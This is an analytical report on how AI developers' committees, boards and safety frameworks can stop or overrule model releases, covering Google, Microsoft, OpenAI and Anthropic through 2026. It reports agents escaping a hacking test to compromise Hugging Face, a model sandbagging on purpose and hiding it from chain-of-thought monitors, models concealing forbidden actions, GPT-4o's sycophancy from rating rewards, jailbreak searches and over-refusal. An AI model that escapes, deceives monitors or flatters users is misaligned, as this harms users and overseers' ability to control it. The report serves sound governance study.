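Committee members work for the companies whose products they review, and the managers who set up a committee can usually change its membership or close it. Google's ATRC is an extreme case because senior executives sit on it, so it can restrain a product team but is little check on management. Its decisions can still matter commercially. In 2021 it ruled that Google could cautiously continue research on large language models but should not launch any without a full review under the company's AI principles.

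Management can also remove critics. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reported that Google forced out Gebru, a researcher who had warned that AI can spread racism. Google's progress update mentions only that "a prominent researcher left". The dispute was not about a committee's veto, so it isn't evidence that Google overrode one. But committee members who saw what happened to Gebru also worked for Google, so management could remove them too.

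Management also controls the rules that a committee applies. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications the company would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. Google removed the list in February 2025. The lending refusal had not depended on the list, since the committee cited the separate principle on unfair bias. But reviewers who object to a weapons or surveillance project can no longer cite an explicit public promise against it.

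Microsoft publishes the most about how often it reviews products. A project needs a Sensitive Uses review if its use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company has handled more than 1,900 such cases since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. About 30% of that year's cases involved systems built for particular customers.

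These figures show that the process is busy, but not how often it stops anything. The test proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would also require Microsoft to report how many decisions changed after a challenge. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports the company's claim that it has declined to build and deploy specific applications. In one of Microsoft's published examples for 2026, Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, went through a Sensitive Uses review, gained safeguards such as asking the user before certain actions, and became generally available in June. Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council that oversees the whole programme, and they also share responsibility for the company's commercial success.

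The best evidence that these committees have some real power is that they gave up business, which a committee that existed only for show would have little reason to do. Google Cloud turned down at least four lending proposals in a market it had wanted to enter. Microsoft took features away from paying customers, and IBM's board rejected a client's request for screening during a pandemic, when demand for it was high.

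Self-interest could partly explain the refusals. The companies told Reuters that acting responsibly was also in their financial interest, and a scandal over racist lending software might have cost Google more than the contracts were worth. None of the companies told Reuters how much revenue it had lost, and none of the refused products was central to its company's business. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, expected companies to be less willing to refuse when it would cost them more. He told Reuters that companies asked to give up profits for the good of society reply, "What about our shareholders and our competitors?" He wanted laws that would bind every vendor equally, so that a company that refused a product would not lose the sale to a rival.

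## OpenAI: who can overrule a decision to launch

Since withholding GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI has written down who decides on a launch and who can overrule that person. The decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Three bodies outside management have had some power to intervene: a joint safety board with Microsoft, OpenAI's own board of directors, and a committee of that board. No public record shows any of them stopping a launch.

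### The joint board with Microsoft

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and builds OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could be the first to release a new model. The two companies set up a Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before release. Microsoft described the arrangement in a statement of its safety policies for the British government's 2023 AI summit. It said the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review, and that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft did not name the board's members in the statement.

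In late 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version on Bing users in India without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* in June 2024. He said that the board did nothing to prevent a wider rollout once it found out. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it said that Bing had in fact run small tests with an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had approved them only afterwards.

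OpenAI's directors learned about the missing approval from an employee, not from management. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in *The Wall Street Journal*, the employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting and asked whether he knew about the breach. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork, it showed approval for only one.

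The India test was small, and nobody has shown that it harmed anyone. But Microsoft already had a copy of the model and could run it without asking. A body that approves releases can stop only the ones it hears about beforehand.

### The board of directors

OpenAI's own board also had difficulty finding out what management was doing. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

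The dismissal showed how hard it was for the directors to use even their strongest power against management, although it was not a decision about a launch. In December 2023, with a new board in place, OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required for dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, the chief executive or his delegate made the decisions and the board could reverse them. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff would receive regular reports on the latest evidence of risk. The board would receive documents on decisions without having to ask for them, which addressed the problem that the India test and the ChatGPT launch had exposed.

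The directors' right to reverse a launch decision is weaker than a rule requiring their consent before launch, because management's decision stands if they do nothing. The right is still valuable for models that OpenAI hosts and can switch off.

The framework's first big test was the original GPT-4o, in May 2024. That July, *The Washington Post* reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had compressed safety testing into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had already set. One said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If a launch date is set before the test results are in, anyone who wants to overrule the decision has only days to do so.

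### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, with Altman among its members. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and OpenAI announced that it would be an independent part of the board. Management would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with their safety concerns. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, former general counsel of Sony. The committee reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model, which OpenAI released in September.

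The committee gained more power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A non-profit had controlled the business since 2019, and OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that can raise money from shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. They agreed not to, on several conditions:

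- The committee belongs to the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and oversees safety across the whole group.
- It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
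- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, although he may attend the company board's meetings.

The second condition is unusual because the committee may refuse a model that passes the usual tests. Under most rules for AI releases, including OpenAI's own framework, release decisions depend on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI can also revise its framework whenever it likes, but it agreed to these terms with two state officials.

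The committee's independence has limits. Its members depend on management for most of what they know about a model. When the restructuring took effect, the foundation and the company had almost the same directors, and the terms gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors were not also on the company's board. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

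By the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, OpenAI does well in having a published power, a start date and a publicly identifiable chair. But it has not published a count of decisions that changed after a challenge or an example of a stop, nor has it said that there were none. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee has quietly forced changes to several models or approved everything. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, but a yearly count would not reveal those details.

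### The Preparedness Framework

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the trial framework with a second version. It covers three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. In each, OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones. The thresholds have different consequences:

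| Rating | What it means for cyberattacks | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model removes a bottleneck to attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | The model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans a release |

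The April 2025 text also requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's staff test the model and write one report on its capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership appoints, reads both and recommends a next step, such as approving the release, testing further or strengthening the protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the group's members as leaders from across the company. Altman or his delegate then decides whether to launch. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse it.

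The Safety Advisory Group can only advise. It includes the people who know the model best, and an executive who ignored its written objection would be taking a considerable risk if the model later did harm. But the group doesn't publish its recommendations, so it lacks the influence that public advice can have. OpenAI also sets no numerical limit that someone else could use to check its most important judgement, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

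One clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

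The clause rests on the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI also used for GPT-2, but it makes OpenAI's strictness depend partly on its least careful competitor. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, and OpenAI then releases one with safeguards that are somewhat better but weaker than it had planned. A third developer with a similar clause can then cite two releases instead of one. Each adjustment may look harmless, but together they lower the standard. OpenAI's promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly is the best protection against this, because it gives regulators and critics a chance to object.

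The framework also covers only these dangerous capabilities. A model can have none of them and still behave badly toward users, as OpenAI found within two weeks of publishing the second version.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o, its main model at the time, to ChatGPT's users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and was likely to call a user's reckless plan brave.

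OpenAI published an account of the mistake in May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. During training, developers reward a model for good answers, and this update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

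Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In a trial comparing it with the old version, the small group of users who got the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talked to the model to judge its behaviour, said that it felt slightly off. None of the standard tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and the testers' impressions. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

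By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI could withdraw the model this quickly because it ran on computers the company controlled. The withdrawal did not help users who had already acted on bad advice.

Like the ethics adviser in the contract-signing example, who can write a memo, the expert testers could raise concerns but couldn't stop the launch. If OpenAI always obeyed them, it might never release anything, because testers probably feel that something is off about many updates that turn out fine. OpenAI has not published how often they raise such concerns. The episode does show that good scores are weak evidence about a problem the tests don't measure. The user trial was misleading because flattery raised the score.

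OpenAI then changed its rules so that its safety review would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on testers' judgements or rough indirect measures even when user trials looked good. It also planned to build tests for sycophancy and to let some users try updates early and comment on them. The change widened the grounds for refusal beyond catastrophic risks, but it did not give testers a veto, and OpenAI did not name a person who would have to stop a similar launch.

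### GPT-6 Astra

The Critical rating went unused until August 2026. That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke out and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to Fortune (2026). The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and an unreleased model that it has since deactivated.

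A stronger model, Astra, was not involved. But on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and so were many tests and experiments that did not yet meet new security rules.

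The new rules gave some employees the power to stop a model's activity, at least inside the company. Automated monitors now run whenever models of this class use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The default in unclear cases is therefore to pause, whereas under the Preparedness Framework a launch goes ahead unless somebody senior intervenes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

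It is debatable whether these pauses were the halt that the framework demands. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that after the two weeks the company continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and that it restarted the large run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place. The document says Critical safeguards must prevent malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with Astra, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that Astra takes by itself. These aims are sensible, but an outsider could not use them to judge whether a particular set of safeguards is good enough.

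OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after it first warned that the rating might apply.

The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts set Astra to work on a widely used web browser and watched without helping. In 29 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

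Outside testers also found a large improvement, but differed slightly from OpenAI on the limits of Astra's abilities. The security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and according to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating therefore rested to a considerable extent on OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate, since the rating brought it extra cost and delay, although a frightening rating can also advertise a model's power.

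In its one sentence on the approval, OpenAI says that an internal report informed "our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This follows the framework exactly. The sentence does not name the person who decided or mention the Safety and Security Committee.

### What ordinary users did not get

OpenAI released Astra to the public but withheld some of its capabilities. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests for help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate programs scan conversations and block dangerous answers that Astra gives despite this training. Other monitors look for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI also restricts or bans accounts that repeatedly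 ask for dangerous help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these systems would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Verified security professionals can apply for a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI gave access for advanced security work to a small group of testers first and planned to widen it in phases. Its tests show how much the two kinds of access differ:

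| Share of tasks Astra completed | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test an organisation's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests. The arrangement is a limited release of one capability inside a general release of the model. It avoids the main drawback of withholding Astra altogether: millions of people with no interest in hacking would lose a useful tool. But the capability is still in the model everybody uses, so the refusal to release it more widely depends on the safeguards working.

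Four outside companies tested OpenAI's safeguards by looking for a trick that would defeat them while leaving the model capable of useful attacks. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new tricks that got the model to help write attacks. The company fixed the weaknesses it found, but such searches can't establish that none remain.

The weakest point is the monitoring of Astra itself. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In one experiment, testers told Astra to answer questions badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that also had access to Astra's actions did much better in several other tests, and caught every attack on a decoy system. OpenAI also found that Astra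 was less inclined than its predecessor to break rules. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, judged that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test whether it does so when working as an agent.

OpenAI reported these results candidly in the system card and launched anyway. One could reasonably defend the launch on the ground that Astra behaved better than the model it replaced, which was already in public use. One could also argue that a model with Critical capabilities should have to meet a higher standard than its predecessor. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership chooses between these views.

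### GPT-6.2 Astra and the British test

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents them as products for professional work, available in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API. Both are rated Critical for cyberattacks, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The previous cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol, was rated High in September. The Critical rating, which had interrupted OpenAI's training in August, now applied to its model for everyday work. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not. Under the framework, the decision to release both models again belonged to OpenAI's leadership.

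Outside testers had some influence on this launch. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, got access on 26 October and switched off the separate programs that block dangerous answers. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) recounts that an early version then rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of biological orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup layer. SecureBio could not have stopped the launch, but it reported its first findings 18 days beforehand, which gave OpenAI time to fix the problem.

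The strongest independent evidence on the Critical rating was published after both Astra models were on sale. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, imitated a company with hardened defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without help in every run they completed and did original security research along the way, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

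The conditions favoured the models. AISI tested them with their safeguards off, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out. Even so, progress had been very fast. Earlier in 2026, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simpler simulated network, succeeding in only three of ten attempts.

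AISI concluded that its result supported OpenAI's Critical rating. The result doesn't show whether OpenAI was right to launch, because AISI had switched off the safeguards on which that decision depended. It does make misjudging those safeguards more dangerous, because if someone steals the weights or finds a reliable way around the safeguards, a serious attack on an undefended network might cost a few hundred dollars.

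### A proposal for shared limits

All these powers apply only to OpenAI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limits for every leading developer. Downes (2026), which has the same title, quotes the two principles they proposed: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans.

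Under its framework, OpenAI assesses whether a model could cause severe harm and whether safeguards would prevent it. Altman and Brockman give a ground for refusal that is new for the company. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that does what people want, could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, developers should hold back some systems that work well and have no known fault. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future.

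A shared limit would address the unilateralist's curse, under which the least worried developer decides for everyone. It would also counter the clause in OpenAI's framework that allows the company to relax its safeguards after a rival's release. But the two principles don't specify who would set the limits, who would judge the safeguards, or what would happen to a developer that ignored them. Because the limits can rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair for limits that developers can move at will, but it seems too harsh for limits that move only after a developer has proved something, since these could still cause long delays. Landymore (2026) points out in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman runs one of the few companies that could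 slow down by itself.

Any such agreement needs a way to measure how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, before each word, assigns a probability to every possible next word. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N words that actually came next, then

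perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity for every developer's models.

Perplexity is easy to measure and falls fairly smoothly as developers train larger models on more text. Developers can often predict it before a training run, so they could agree in advance not to start one. Ordinary benchmarks lack these advantages, and models soon answer nearly every question on them correctly.

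On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with others on the problem. He objected to using perplexity as the measure because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

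The first and third objections are connected. A model learns to predict text in the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning comes later and can make the model much better at writing software or finding security flaws without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the agreed limit could therefore stop improving the first stage and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead. Its model would become more capable while its perplexity stayed the same. That shift could even make models less safe, because reinforcement learning can teach them to earn the reward without doing what the developer intended. OpenAI listed this problem among the growing risks in August.

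A developer could also easily game the test by training a model to predict the passages a little worse while keeping its other skills, or by reporting the figure for a weaker version. Independent testers with secret passages and access to the real model could catch some of this, but the agreement would then depend on giving them access and authority that AISI and SecureBio do not have today.

Perplexity also fits poorly with a limit defined "relative to people". Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that humans were already worse at predicting the next word than fairly small language models, which could do very little else as well as a person. A perplexity score can rank two models trained in similar ways, but it can't show how far either exceeds human ability. Developers would have to measure that with other tests and then convert the result into a perplexity limit, and they would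 have to redo the conversion whenever their training methods changed.

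## Anthropic's and Google's decisions to withhold their strongest models in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days after confirming that its cyberattack capability was Critical. In the same year, Anthropic and Google announced models with strong hacking skills without releasing them to the public. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to organisations that would use it to defend software. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with much the same restriction. Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview nearly six months after announcing it, while Google opened Argon to ordinary customers after 13 days.

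### The review before internal use

Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and for the first time it delayed its own staff's access to a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and risks, describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before wide internal use, intended to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. The model passed, and staff got an early version on 24 February.

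A day is long enough to catch a frequent fault but not a rare one. Suppose a model does something forbidden once in every 10,000 tasks. Reviewers who watch it perform 1,000 tasks have about a 10% chance of seeing this even once. If a company then gives the model 100,000 tasks a week, it can expect ten incidents in that time.

Anthropic later saw its models occasionally take actions that were clearly off limits and, more rarely still, seem to hide what they had done. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on harm that Mythos Preview might cause by itself, attributes the hiding to earlier versions of the model. The company also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they posed significant risks with this model, but wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones.

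These findings matter because Anthropic relied heavily on Mythos Preview. Its staff used the model for coding, data generation, research and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement, but it could not change who had access to what.

### Project Glasswing

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers and, without human help, worked out how to exploit them. Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step attack on AISI's simulated network, which is independent evidence of this skill.

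Engineers have to find software flaws to repair them, and attackers have to find them to exploit them, so Anthropic could hardly release the model's skill at finding flaws for only the first use. It decided against general availability and set up Project Glasswing, which offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for use only in cybersecurity.

A critical forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, quotes the announcement at length. The eleven launch partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical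 software. Many of the partners had used the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

A short list like this can protect many people, because when Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. It does much less for a hospital that runs old custom software, since none of the partners is likely to check that code. The list also gave some companies an advantage, because security firms outside the project had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks without the tool those two were using.

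The head start could last only until someone else offered a similar model. Four months later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was better than Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, at finding known flaws, and GLM-5.3's weights were soon public. A partner that took six months to repair its software may have finished after attackers could download a capable tool.

Anthropic relaxed its refusal by releasing other models. In April it wrote that it would use what it learned from Mythos Preview to develop its next generally available models and their safeguards. By June it had publicly released newer models under the names Mythos and Fable, which the US government then briefly forced it to suspend. *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, an Agence France-Presse report of 1 October in Hürriyet Daily News, confirms that the Preview itself stayed with a small number of trusted organisations.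 Anthropic therefore kept the Preview restricted, but the public waited only about two months for a model of that family.

### A refusal that the policy did not require

Anthropic has a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for managing catastrophic risks from its models. By catastrophic it means harms on the scale of "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One might expect that a model too dangerous to sell had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. But Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under the policy, the company had assessed four dangers and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low:

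| Danger | Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Risk very low but not negligible, given the safeguards |
| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | Risk low even if the public had the model, with substantial uncertainty |
| Harmful actions by the model itself | Risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| AI that dramatically speeds up research, including research on AI | Threshold not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

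Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks by malicious users, although OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both do. This resolves most of the apparent contradiction, because Anthropic refused a general release over a danger that its policy's thresholds did not cover. It reported its hacking tests in a separate part of the system card.

The four conclusions were also less certain than they look in the table. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied instead on performance trends, which it calls "highly noisy", and on the impressions of its staff. For the research threshold, it had to judge whether the model could compress two years of progress into one. Progress had been faster than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research.

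In a trial, biologists with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Specialists could consistently produce largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model mostly helps people who already have the expertise.

On a favourable view, Anthropic's refusal was good judgement that went beyond the rules. A written policy covers the dangers that people foresaw and knew how to measure when they wrote it, and a new model may have others. Someone must then be free to refuse for a reason the policy doesn't cover, as the reviewer of the contract-signing agent was. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model by refusing. It could have gained good publicity for its policy by crediting it with the decision, but it published the footnote instead.

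On an unfavourable view, the rules failed at their one purpose, because Anthropic's main safety policy would have let it sell a model that it considered too dangerous for the public. A refusal that no rule requires is also easy to reverse. If Anthropic had changed its mind in May because a rival was taking its customers, it would not have broken the policy, and outsiders would have had no threshold to hold it to.

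Both views fit what happened in April, because Anthropic's management was willing to withhold Mythos Preview. The decision is decent evidence of management's caution but almost no evidence of the policy's strength, which would show if the policy stopped a release that management wanted. The evidence of caution is also limited, because Anthropic kept using the model for its own research and coding. It gave up revenue but kept the competitive advantage of having a better model than anyone else.

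### What version 3 of the policy changed

The policy was originally meant to bind Anthropic's management even if it was unwilling. In the first version, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 2 required the company to determine whether a given "AI Safety Level" applied to each model. Each level was a set of required protections, so a model that crossed a threshold had to have the protections for that level.

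Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, loosened that connection. The company must still say whether a model has crossed the thresholds, but the policy now lists them under recommendations for the whole industry. The policy relies more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the overall risk from all its models. *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop training when it could not guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Under the new text, it would delay development if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that it made little sense to commit to stopping alone while competitors raced ahead.

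His argument is the unilateralist's curse from the cautious developer's side, in which a careful company that stops alone gives up its influence and prevents little. About six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public on its own. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because withholding the model left Anthropic free to keep training and using its models, whereas the old pledge could have stopped its research. The refusal also did some good, even if others caught up within months, because the partners could repair software in the meantime.

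Unlike a threshold, a Risk Report can cover dangers that interact or that nobody has managed to turn into a test, and it requires a company to state how large it thinks the total risk is. But a conclusion of "low, with substantial uncertainty" doesn't determine what must happen next.

### Who decides at Anthropic

For an update such as the one on Mythos Preview, specialists write up their findings on the model and collect comments from colleagues. The material then goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, who makes "the ultimate determination". Anthropic gave the post to Kaplan in October 2024.

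The officer determines only how a new model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Since the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, someone must have made that decision outside this process. The system card says only that "we decided" to release the model to a small number of partners.

Version 2 was clearer about senior leaders' roles. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision to go ahead with a model, and had to share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting on it. Anthropic created the trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to eventually elect a majority of its directors. The board also had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Both bodies could object to a release, but Anthropic did not need their consent. The trust's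 strongest power is choosing directors, which is far too slow to affect a release planned for the following week.

Anthropic does better than OpenAI on one point of the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, because it has publicly used its power to stop a release. It does worse on another point, because nobody outside the company can say who held that power.

Outsiders could advise Anthropic on Mythos Preview and its risk report, but they had no power to withhold a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, which tested it for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control, and it considered their results in its own assessment. Anthropic also promised to show some external reviewers the passages it had removed from the public risk report and ask whether each removal was appropriate. A reviewer who sees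 the full text can at least tell the public if the company has hidden something embarrassing.

On September 29, 2026, Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, were among the technology executives who signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to police the risks of their own AI systems, so the companies still decide whether to stop a release.

### The complaint about a late risk discussion

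When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the last Risk Report, version 3.0 of the policy required it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed its risk analysis. The same requirement applied when Anthropic internally used a new model that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. For internal use, the company had to publish the discussion within 30 days of determining that the requirement applied.

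Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, together with the announcement. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this was probably too late under the first rule. In the system card, Anthropic cites the rule about releasing a more capable model as a reason for its discussion, although only selected organisations had access. By the paper's reasoning, if giving the model to some 40 organisations counts as a public deployment, so does giving it to the launch partners weeks earlier. Those partners run much of the internet, so a model that misbehaved on their systems could have done great damage.

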